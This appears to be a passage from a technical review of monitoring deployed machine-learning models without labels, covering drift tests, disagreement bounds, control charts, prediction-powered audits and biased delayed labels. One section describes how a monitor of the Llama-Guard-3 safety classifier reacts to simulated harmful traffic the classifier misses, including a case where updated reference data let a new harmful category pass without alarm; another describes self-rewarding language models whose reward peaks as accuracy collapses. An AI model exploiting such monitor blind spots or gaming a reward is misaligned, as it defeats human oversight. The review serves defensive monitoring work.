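| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave an almost exact estimate when behaviour had changed, but after the failed join its estimate was worse than one that assumed no change. An operator who corrects an estimate before checking the pipeline can therefore make it less accurate.

The remedies differ too. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, point out that retraining may be unavoidable if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but won't fix a defective sensor. Their method uses optimal transport to find the likely earlier version of each new case. It then restores different combinations of features to their earlier values to estimate how much each feature contributed to the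 loss of performance. The method suits problems like a dirty camera lens, which changes the image without changing the correct label.

### Inputs that the reference data never covered

If the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, no program should be able to tell them apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, turn this into a test, with the kind of classifier that PAPE uses to calculate its weights:

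1. Train the classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of the reference cases and half of the window.
2. Measure its accuracy on the other halves. With equal numbers of old and new cases, guessing gives 50%.
3. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

On 500 held-out cases, 269 correct answers (53.8%) are enough for an alarm at the 5% level. At that level, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

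The classifier's output for each case also shows how well the reference data cover it. With equal numbers of old and new cases, an output of 0.99 means such inputs are about 99 times as common in the window as in the reference data. Any accuracy estimate for them is based on very few labelled cases, or none. An operator could raise a separate alarm when more than, say, 5% of the window has an output above 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest showing staff the cases with the highest outputs so they can see what is new.

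That list is useful because overall accuracy can miss a small group. If 1% of the window consists of a completely new kind of case and the rest is unchanged, the best possible classifier would reach only 50.5%. Harmless differences can also raise accuracy. If the inputs include the date, the classifier can separate old from new perfectly, so operators should remove such columns first. The test also can't detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same.

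### Changes in confidence and predicted classes

A change in the mix of easy and hard cases often changes the distribution of confidence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of cases at or below each confidence level in the reference data and in the window, and takes the largest difference. Suppose 20% of 5,000 reference cases have a confidence of 0.7 or less, compared with 29% of the 500 cases in the window, and the difference is smaller at every other confidence level. The statistic is 0.09, which is above the limit of about 0.06 for the 5% significance level, so the test raises an alarm. If the model gives a score for each of ten classes, Rabanser and colleagues test each score separately at the 0.5% level to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

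For predicted classes, the usual statistic is chi-squared, which sums (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over every class in both samples. In the clinic example, "flu" answers fell from 600 to 360 per 1,000 patients. Chi-squared is about 115, far above the 5% limit of 3.84.

Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Testing the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best, even though earlier researchers had designed it for label shift and many of the alterations were of other kinds. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection, though the gain varied widely between models and methods. Operators should therefore try a test on their own data, at the window size they plan to use, before relying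 on it.

However, large windows can raise alarms over trivial differences, because the KS limit falls below 0.01 with 50,000 cases in each sample. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Many companies therefore measure the size of a change with the population stability index (PSI):

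PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2. In the clinic, the PSI of the predicted classes is about 0.24, so the alarm would go off. The limit stays the same as the window grows, but it has no particular connection to accuracy. In the same paper's tests on 11 years of consumer loans, ordinary changes over time pushed the combined severity score to its maximum in later windows, so it could not rise any further if a new problem appeared.

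All these tests miss failures that leave the model's outputs unchanged, including confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

### Disagreement with a second model

When two models give different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Suppose each model was wrong on 10% of the reference cases and they disagreed on 12%. If they now disagree on 26%, their error rates must add up to at least 26%, so at least one model is wrong on 13% of cases or more. This bound holds under any kind of shift, but it doesn't show which model is worse. A rise in disagreement from 12% to 18% wouldn't show that either model had become less accurate, because the original error rates already add up to 20%.

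More sensitive alarms need assumptions about the shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M, which compares a model with many variants of itself:

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible outputs for each case, so that software can draw many slightly different sets of answers.
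2. Take a sample of held-out cases the size of a monitoring window. Draw many sets of answers, measure how often each disagrees with the main model, and keep the highest rate. Repeat this for many samples.
3. Do the same for each deployment window, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is above the 95th percentile of the held-out rates.

Steps 2 and 3 need no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on heart-disease records, photographs, tissue images and hospital records. They report few false alarms when shifts were harmless, and detection rates competitive with those of other methods when shifts were harmful.

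D3M's statistic partly repeats what confidence already shows. Each variant picks its answers at random from its class probabilities, so if the main model has a confidence of 0.7, even an identical variant would disagree with it about 30% of the time (before D3M's temperature adjustment). The variants also share every layer except the last, so an error in the shared layers may never produce a disagreement.

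Separately built models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. Choosing a second model from another company is sensible, but the operator should check on reference data that its errors differ from the first model's.

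### Why alarms and accuracy come apart

Tests for drift (changes in the data) don't measure errors, so the size of an alarm is a poor guide to the harm. The clinic's chi-squared test would give the same alarm if feverish patients had gone elsewhere, which raises accuracy by three points, or if the flu season had ended, which lowers it by eight.

Many changes in the data do no harm. The model may not rely on the feature that changed, or the new cases may be easier. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises tests on single features because they take no account of the model's performance and can be too sensitive. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that treating every shift as a loss of accuracy leads to unnecessary retraining.

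Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. In the example where two teams swapped duties, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and nothing in the log changed. Less extreme cases are probably more common. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 20% on the patients of one clinic, who make up 2% of its cases. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.4 points, and a test on the whole window may not detect the drop.

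### Testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20 on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With four independent tests a day, it is 99.8%. Staff who investigate several false alarms a month will soon start to ignore the alarms.

Control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s for factory production, use stricter limits. A p-chart tracks the share of items that fail a criterion. Without labels, an operator can't chart the share of wrong answers, but can chart the share with low confidence. If that share was 20% in the reference data and each window has 500 cases, its standard deviation across windows is about 1.8 percentage points. The usual limits, three standard deviations either side of 20%, are 14.6% and 25.4%.

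When nothing has changed, a point falls outside these limits about 0.27% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% over 30 daily windows and 63% over a year. Kivimäki and colleagues describe the limits as giving a 99.7% probability that a point outside them reflects a real change, but 99.7% is the probability that a point falls inside them when nothing has changed. If only one window in 1,000 contained a real change, and the chart caught all of them, there would be about 2.7 false alarms for every real change.

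The chart also assumes that every case has the same chance of low confidence, that cases are independent, and that the procedure never varies. Weekend traffic can break the first assumption, so an operator may need separate charts for weekdays and weekends. The chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the share of low-confidence cases rose from 20% to 22%, it would take about 29 windows on average to raise an alarm. Extra rules, such as an alarm after eight points in a row on the same side of the average, catch these changes sooner but add false alarms.

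Sequential tests can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of a model. Many use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that an operator can check after every case. With a 95% sequence, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most 5%. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so alarms come later.

Averaging over the whole period since launch, as some of these tests do, also delays detection. If a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 3,000 cases and 20% for the next 1,000, its running average is only 12.5%.

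Researchers have built sequential tests for particular kinds of shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) tests for a change in label frequencies without using the labels. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm only for severe ones.

### Testing for harm instead of change

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims to raise an alarm only when errors increase. The method trains a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's errors, and uses labelled reference data to choose a threshold above which the second model flags a case.

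Suppose the second model flags 12% of reference cases, including 10% with large errors and 2% flagged by mistake. In deployment it flags 20%. If mistaken flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 18% of cases must now have large errors. The test puts a confidence sequence around this lower bound and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the reference rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

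Without labels, the operator can't check the assumption about mistaken flags. A shift towards cases that look difficult but that the model handles well would violate it and could cause a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the related point that monitors without labels must assume something about calibration to guarantee their false-alarm rate.

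On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. Amoukou and colleagues also tested natural shifts by training income classifiers on 2014 census data from each US state and applying them to other states and years. There the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 1.9% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small. Even so, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model's error hasn't increased, though an alarm is worth investigating.

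*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 signals, including confidence, entropy and energy, to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers is correct. The filter assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin, and returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

Suppose the margin is three points, and estimated accuracy is 90% on the reference data and 89% in the window. If the difference has a standard error of one point, the test statistic is (−1 + 3) / 1 = 2, which is above the 5% limit of about 1.64, so the filter returns "suitable". If the standard error is two points, the statistic is 1 and the filter returns "inconclusive". An ordinary drift test on a window this small might find no significant change, which staff could easily mistake for evidence that the model is still performing well.

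Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, with the margin set to zero. In the 8,400 where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never returned "suitable". These experiments reused 46 portions of one dataset and three trained models, so they are far from independent. The false-alarm guarantee requires knowing the calibration error on the new data, which can't be measured without labels. The method also covers only covariate shift.

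### Monitoring a safety classifier

Sandoval and Topcu show in more detail how a monitor behaves over time. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, monitors a safety classifier that labels each exchange between a user and a chatbot "safe" or "unsafe". A label counts as wrong if a separate language model judges that it conflicts with the operator's written policy.

The method trains two probes on the classifier's internal activations, one to estimate whether a "safe" answer is correct and one for "unsafe" answers. A single estimate for both could be too high for one kind of answer and too low for the other, as with the skin clinic's "harmless" and "melanoma" answers. Separate probes increased agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons.

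For each kind of answer, the monitor counts how often the estimated chance of being correct falls below 0.5 and below 0.95. It uses a running score to compare these counts with the rates in the first 2,000 exchanges. If the normal rate is 5% and the monitor is set to detect a rise to 10%, each counted exchange adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.69 to the score, and every other exchange subtracts 0.05. The score never goes below zero. It tends to fall when the rate is normal and rise when the rate is 10%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit.

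Sandoval and Topcu excluded ten categories of harm, such as fraud, violence and disinformation, from the probes' initial training. They then added one category at a time to ordinary traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. They repeated this ten times per category with the classifier Llama-Guard-3. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had passed since the increase began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

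All 100 alarms correctly came from the "safe" side, because the new material mostly led the classifier to miss harmful exchanges. When the researchers instead added harmless exchanges that the classifier wrongly blocked, all the alarms came from the "unsafe" side. The monitor therefore also shows which kind of error is growing.

The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs (16%) on traffic with nothing added. That is within the design limit of 30% but high for a system whose alarms staff must respond to. The 90 runs reused a single stream of traffic, so the true rate is uncertain.

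The monitor uses trained probes rather than the classifier's confidence, and building them takes labelled examples and access to the classifier's internals. A KS test on the classifier's own score also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 runs. This simpler test was arguably the better choice for detection alone.

The probes were much better at identifying individual errors. On this traffic, they caught 35% of the unsafe exchanges that Llama-Guard-3 had passed, while a version using only the classifier's confidence score caught 10%. Many of the missed exchanges had confident "safe" answers.

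The researchers also tested an alarm based on ATC's confidence threshold, and it raised a false alarm in all 90 runs. The share of cases below the threshold was 6.1% in the data used to set the limit and 7.3% in the ordinary traffic that followed. Even a slight difference between the reference sample and normal traffic can make a sequential alarm useless.

Updating the reference data also carries a risk. In five longer tests, Sandoval and Topcu introduced one category after another, retrained the probes after each alarm, and added the new category to the reference traffic. In two of these tests, the last category raised no alarm. By then, earlier categories made up 54% of the reference traffic in one test and 43% in the other, so additional harmful material hardly changed the counts. All the drift in the study was simulated, and real campaigns may grow faster or more slowly.

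### Models that adapt to become more confident

Some systems keep training a model on the unlabelled cases it receives in use, a practice called test-time adaptation. A common version, TENT, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. This can raise the confidence of a prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Adaptation can help for a while. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025), TENT kept errors on increasingly noisy photographs at an acceptable level for longer. But *COME* (2024) found that accuracy rose briefly and then fell quickly, until the model collapsed to a trivial solution. *AETTA* (2024) shows a failed adaptation in which confidence rose as accuracy dropped and the predictions narrowed to a few classes. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025),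 TENT tripled the calibration error on noisy photographs, even though the kind of noise never changed.

An operator who watched for falling confidence would mistake these failures for improvements. A fixed threshold doesn't work either, because confidence levels shift overall as the model changes. Schirmer and colleagues extend Amoukou and colleagues' test by running each updated model on 1,000 labelled reference cases to choose a new confidence threshold. Their alarm detected a collapsed model that put every photograph in the same class, and it did not go off on satellite images where errors had risen but remained acceptable. A test that simply replaced errors with one minus confidence, without the extra steps, missed the harmful rise in all but one case.

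The improved alarm failed under severe shifts when the adaptation changed only the model's last layer. Confidence then varied too little between cases to separate right answers from wrong ones, and using each case's distance to the nearest class worked better. Confirming that the alarm's assumption holds requires labels from deployment in every version.

Language models can fail in a similar way when developers train them to agree with themselves. One method samples several answers to each question and rewards the model for matching the majority. Ding (2026) reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this improves reasoning at first, but the reward eventually approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that sampling more answers per question sped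 up the collapse for several rewards based on agreement or certainty. One certainty measure stayed stable but brought little improvement.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on confidence can also make a model better. Because confidence rises whether the model improves or collapses, operators of models trained this way should track the mix of answers, keep a frozen copy for comparison, and rerun the labelled reference cases after every update. These checks would catch a collapse, but not errors that occur only on new kinds of input.

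### From alarm pattern to likely cause

Several checks together narrow down the cause better than any single check. Unless stated otherwise, the common patterns in the table are for a model that doesn't adapt.

| Pattern | Likely causes | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, zeros or old timestamps rise suddenly | Failed join, stale table or broken sensor | Repair the pipeline and recalculate the affected windows |
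| Many checks change at the same moment | New software, model version or prompt | Compare the time with the release log |
| A classifier separates old inputs from new, but confidence is steady | Harmless change of format, or a new group on which the model may be overconfident | Look at the most unfamiliar cases |
| Confidence falls, and the mix of predicted classes is steady | Harder or noisier inputs | Estimate accuracy again and check image or text quality |
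| The mix of predicted classes changes, and confidence within each class is steady | Label shift or covariate shift | Look for outside figures on how common each label is |
| Two models disagree more, and confidence is steady | At least one model may be making more errors, possibly on unfamiliar inputs | Examine the cases on which they disagree |
| Confidence rises in a model that doesn't adapt | Easier cases, or inputs that cause overconfidence | Check which groups have grown |
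| Confidence rises in an adapting model, and its predictions narrow to a few classes | Collapse | Return to the frozen copy |
| Alarms recur on the same days each week | Normal weekly variation | Use separate reference data for those days |
| No alarm | No important change, concept shift, errors that both models share, or a change too small to detect | Label a sample of cases on a regular schedule |

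## Using a small number of labels to check the estimate

Even a few labels let an operator test the assumptions behind an accuracy estimate based on confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence over 10,000 new cases is 0.90. If someone labels a random sample of those cases, the share of the sample that the model got right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on all 10,000. This holds under any kind of distribution shift, however badly calibrated the model is.

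### What a random audit adds

A random audit can reveal concept shift that does not show up in the log. In the example where two teams swapped duties, twenty random labels would almost certainly have revealed the fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.50. The chance of 14 or fewer correct answers out of 20 is about 1% if accuracy is 0.90, and about 98% if it is 0.50.

Smaller changes take more labels. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of n labels is

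1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 points with 100 labels and about plus or minus 3 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

Rare errors are harder to measure. In an earlier example, a model answered "yes" to 100 cases, 80 of them correctly, and "no" to another 10,000, 50 of which were actually positive. An audit of 200 random "no" answers would contain one missed positive on average, and none 37% of the time. If the audit contained none, the 95% upper limit on the share of misses among the "no" answers would be about 3/200, or 1.5%. That would be 150 misses among the 10,000, so recall could still be as low as 0.35. An operator who cares about both precision and recall should sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately, and expect the "no" answers to need most of the labels.

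The people labeling the sample should not see the model's answers, which could influence them. If they still mislabel 2% of cases, measured accuracy can be off by up to two percentage points, and a larger sample won't correct this.

### Combining labels with confidence

An operator doesn't have to choose between the labels and the confidence scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. The labelled cases show how far confidence is from the truth on average, and the operator corrects the average confidence of the whole batch by that amount:

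estimate = mean confidence over all cases − mean of (confidence − correctness) over the labelled cases

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the operator labels 200 of the 10,000 cases, and correctness falls 0.06 short of confidence on average. The estimate is then 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

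The 95% margin depends on how much the differences vary between cases:

1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_c² / N)

Here s_d and s_c are the standard deviations of the differences and of the confidence scores, n is the number of labelled cases, and N is the total number of cases. With s_d = 0.3, the margin is about 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 points from the 200 labels alone. Reaching 4.2 points without the confidence scores would take about 300 labels.

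The gain depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose these 10,000 cases are documents that the model sorts into many categories.

| Confidence | Documents | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 9,000 | 0.91 | 810 |
| 0.27 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 790 |
| Average 0.90 | 10,000 | 0.84 | 1,600 |

The model is overconfident by 0.06 in both groups. When overconfidence is the same everywhere, the variance of the differences equals the variance of correctness minus the variance of confidence. Here that is 0.134 − 0.044 = 0.090, so the standard deviation is 0.3. If every document had a confidence of 0.90, the variance of confidence would be zero and the scores would not narrow the interval.

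Poor confidence scores can even widen the margin. If confidence varied just as much but had no relation to correctness, the margin would be 5.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the scores by a weight λ estimated from the data. With λ = 1 the result is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it depends only on the labels, so useless scores can be excluded.

An operator can use the same reasoning to plan an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed, which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions are uninformative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d from a known accuracy, an operator needs roughly (2.8 × standard deviation / d)² labels. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 420 labels when used alone, or 280 when combined with the confidence scores in this example.

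Stronger assumptions can further reduce the number of labels needed. In *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012) assumed that the scores of positive cases and those of negative cases each follow a standard curve, such as a bell curve. This let them estimate a pedestrian detector's precision and recall from its scores and as few as 10 labels. On one set of handwritten digits, the scores didn't fit the assumed curves and the estimate was biased. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume a curve, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population. Last year's labels can therefore correct this month's confidence only if nothing relevant has changed.

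Operators can also collect labels continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tested an alarm that used one labelled and 15 unlabelled photographs at each step as the images became noisier. When it used the model's own confidence, the alarm went off at around step 760, compared with step 790 for an alarm based on labels alone, a modest saving of about 30 labels. More importantly, the limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about calibration, because the labels correct the confidence scores.

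### Which cases to label

Because labels are expensive, evaluators may want to use them on the answers the model is least sure of. The next table shows the results with 200 labels in the document example.

| Method | Labels at confidence 0.97 | Labels at confidence 0.27 | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, labels alone | About 180 | About 20 | 5.1 |
| Random, combined with confidence | About 180 | About 20 | 4.2 |
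| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 180 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Stratified, best division | 173 | 27 | 4.1 |
| Mostly low confidence | 10 | 190 | About 16 |
| Only low confidence | 0 | 200 | No valid interval |

Labelling only the low-confidence documents would miss all 810 confident errors, more than half of all errors. The operator would learn that accuracy on the low-confidence documents is 0.21 rather than the estimated 0.27. If the operator assumed that the other 9,000 confidence scores were right, the overall estimate would fall only from 0.900 to 0.894, although true accuracy is 0.84.

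Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the cases into groups with similar confidence, labelling a random sample from each, and weighting each group's result by its size. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested it on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. For the same precision, it needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on photographs of cars, but it saved no labels on images from a simulated 3D environment. The gains were largest where the model's confidence predicted its errors well.

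Fogliato and colleagues also found, as in the table, that the difference estimator adds little once the sample is stratified. Sampling from each group in proportion to its size is a good default for an operator who sends out all the labelling work at once, because it doesn't require an estimate of how variable each group is.

Active sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, which is higher where the model seems less certain. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator takes the difference between correctness and confidence for each labelled case and divides it by that case's chance of selection. Every case needs a chance above zero, and a very small chance makes the estimate unstable. In the "mostly low confidence" row, each labelled document from the confident group represents 900 documents, so one more model error among those ten documents lowers the estimate by nine points.

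Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this problem on real data. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a survey by the Pew Research Center, using a prediction model trained on little data, whose uncertainty scores were poor. Active sampling gave less precise results than uniform random sampling. Their remedy is to mix the two rules:

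new chance = (1 − ρ) × active chance + ρ × uniform chance

They choose the ρ between 0 and 1 that minimises the estimated variance, with an allowance for errors in that estimate. In the survey, the mixture beat both pure rules. In the document example, an equal mixture of the uniform rule and the "mostly low confidence" rule would put about 95 labels in the confident group and shrink the margin from 16 points to about 5.2. A simple mixture therefore limits the damage from a bad rule, but here it would still be worse than proportional stratification.

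If a hospital has several models that can predict the same label, it can also choose which one to use for each case. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks a cheap model, an expensive one or both for each case, then decides at random whether to request a label from a clinician. A request is more likely when the chosen prediction has a higher expected error. The paper compares this method with active sampling based on a single model.

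| Quantity estimated | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|
| Share of AI-written laboratory summaries that match the patient's record | About 10% at the budget where the two single models do equally well |
| Share of patients with an underactive thyroid | Up to about 40% at the smallest budget, about 20% at the largest |
| Share of statements in AI- and human-written hospital summaries that the record supports | About 15% at the smallest budgets, almost none at the largest |

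The method first needs a set of fully labelled cases to learn where each model makes errors. The budgets in these tests didn't include that set, so a hospital starting without labels would save less. Brawand and colleagues warn that drift can make the learned error estimates obsolete, and that poor estimates can leave some groups of patients with too few labels and hide a decline in model performance for those groups. A hospital could guard against both problems by setting aside part of its labelling budget for a plain random sample with a minimum number of cases from each important group.

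### Requesting labels when uncertainty grows

Instead of auditing on a fixed schedule, an operator can wait until the label-free estimate becomes too uncertain. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, do this for data that change gradually. Their method works as follows:

1. Match the cases in each new batch to similar cases in the previous batch, using optimal transport.
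2. Follow the chain of matches back to the labelled reference data. Each new case then gets a mixture of the labels at the other end of its chains.
3. Use these mixtures to estimate accuracy. Where a case's chains lead to conflicting labels, its correctness is uncertain.
4. When the average uncertainty (the standard deviation of estimated correctness) exceeds 0.1, get real labels for the most uncertain cases.

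The method assumes that each batch differs only slightly from the one before, and that similar cases in consecutive batches have similar chances of each label. Let ε_t be the largest distance between the inputs of consecutive batches, and let L_t be the limit on how fast the chance of a label can change with distance. The error of the estimate is then at most the sum of L_t × ε_t over all the steps, so the bound grows over time.

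In one test, the researchers rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees over 20 steps. The average error was 49 points when using average confidence and 22 when matching each batch directly to the reference data. Matching step by step reduced the error to 10 points, and requesting labels as well reduced it to 7. The advantage was much smaller on altered photographs, where step-by-step matching had an average error of 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for ATC, and adding labels reduced it to 4.9.

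The most realistic test used American yearbook portraits. A model trained to classify gender on portraits from 1930 to 1934 stayed accurate until 1966, then became much worse, and partly recovered by 1996. Koebler and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. Only their method's estimates tracked the fall in accuracy, and with added labels they also tracked the recovery.

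Each intervention used many labels, half of a batch in tests on artificial data. With a neural network and two crescent-shaped classes, the method needed 10 interventions over 100 batches, or 5% of all cases, while choosing cases at random needed 23 interventions. The method would also miss the two teams' swap of duties. The new messages would match old ones whose labels agreed, so uncertainty would stay low and the operator would never request the labels that would reveal the swap. Operators who use such a trigger therefore still need to label some randomly chosen cases on a fixed schedule.

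### Labels that arrive late or only for some decisions

Labels that arrive on their own are free, but they are rarely a random sample. In card fraud, the first labels come from customers who notice a charge quickly. Suppose customers will eventually report 100 frauds that a model missed in January, 60 of them within 30 days. An operator who treated every payment still unreported after 30 days as genuine would count only 60 of the 100 misses.

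If 60% of reports have usually arrived by day 30, the operator can divide the 60 reports received by 0.6 and get the correct total of 100 misses. But this depends on customers continuing to report at the same speed. If a new phone app led customers to file 80 reports by day 30, the same calculation would give 133 misses. Solozobov describes this weakness and adds that the frauds reported early may differ from the rest.

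Other labels never arrive because the decision itself prevents them. In the loan example from the start, a bank that rejects the 60 applicants predicted to default sees that 920 of the other 940 repaid and could report 97.9% accuracy. But half of the 60 would have repaid, so the model's accuracy on all applicants is 95%.

Reweighting can correct the bias if the bank's choice depended only on recorded information. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, use a standard formula to keep test sets up to date:

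weight = share of all cases with labels / share of similar cases with labels

The bank in the earlier example has 500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants, and its model is right about 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. The bank approves 90% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed, choosing at random within each group. Accuracy among the 600 approved applicants is 85%. The weights are 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for the salaried and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for the self-employed. Weighted accuracy is 80%, which matches the model's accuracy on all 1,000 applicants.

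The correction fails if loan officers also relied on something they didn't record, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. Approved applicants could then be more likely to repay than rejected ones with identical records, and a calibration map fitted to the approved applicants would underestimate the risk of default among the rejected ones. The correction also fails if the bank rejects every applicant above a certain risk score, because there are then no labels from that group to weight.

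The bank could instead approve a random tenth of the applicants it would normally reject and give each of them a weight of ten. In the loan example, it would make six such loans, and about three would default at $10,000 each. Six outcomes are too few to estimate precision well, so the bank would have to repeat this for many batches of applicants. Hospitals face a similar problem when doctors take tissue samples mainly from patients whose scans look suspicious, but taking extra samples may carry a medical risk.

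### When proxy evidence is sufficient

Until labels arrive, someone has to decide whether the available evidence is good enough to keep using the model. In the 2026 paper on delayed labels, Solozobov proposes a score for this, which combines four quantities between 0 and 1:

- Completeness (C) is the share of decisions with confirmed labels.
- Freshness (F) falls with the age of the latest labels, as exp(−0.02 × days) in the test on fraud data.
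- Reliability (R) is the model's measured performance, or an estimate from proxies such as its uncertainty.
- Representativeness (P) falls as the inputs move away from the reference data.

The score is

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

where A is 1 when completeness and reliability both reach minimum levels, and shrinks in proportion when either falls short. A score of at least 0.8 counts as sufficient evidence, and a score below 0.5 as insufficient.

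Solozobov tested the proposal on about 590,000 online payments over 182 days. Even without added drift, the score fell from 0.52 on day 30 to 0.41 on day 60, mainly because the labels grew older. The proxy version of the score showed changes in the inputs in all five monitoring windows, but showed none of the drift when only the labels changed. In the last window of that label-only test, the proxy score was 0.29, the same as without drift, while the score calculated with real labels was 0.008.

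The weights and limits are one researcher's judgement, tried on a single dataset with a weak model (an F1 score of 0.13). Solozobov lowered the minimum for reliability from 0.7 to 0.15 to suit that model and says that each organisation must set its own levels. How soon the result becomes "insufficient" also depends heavily on how quickly labels are set to lose freshness.

A more serious problem is that the score undervalues random audits, because completeness measures only the share of cases with labels, and how those cases were chosen matters more. If an operator labels 200 random cases out of 10,000, completeness is 0.02. The minimum is 0.6, so A is at most 0.033 and the evidence counts as insufficient, although those labels are enough to estimate accuracy to within about five points. A bank with labels for every approved loan and no rejected ones would score far higher on completeness,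 even though its sample is biased.

The proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a single number. Its most practical advice is to check real labels at intervals shorter than the longest time the organisation could tolerate an undetected failure.

### What official texts require

Regulators expect monitoring after release but give little guidance on missing labels. According to Solozobov, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, requires banks to keep validating their models, including by analysing outcomes, but does not define adequate evidence when those outcomes are delayed. In Solozobov's reading, such rules rely on outcome data that may not exist yet.

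In medicine, Brawand and colleagues cite the FDA's 2021 action plan for software as a medical device and NIST's 2023 risk management framework as calls for ongoing performance evaluation. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to use two statistical tests, one for changes in the data and one for a loss of performance.

### What a monitoring report should state

A monitoring report should make clear which figures come from labels and which depend on assumptions. For the document model, it could look like this.

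| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 documents from November, all with a confidence score |
| Estimate from confidence alone | 0.90 |
| Last audit | 200 random documents from November, labelled in early December by staff who did not see the model's answers |
| Accuracy after the audit | 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Assumptions | The labels are correct and errors are independent |
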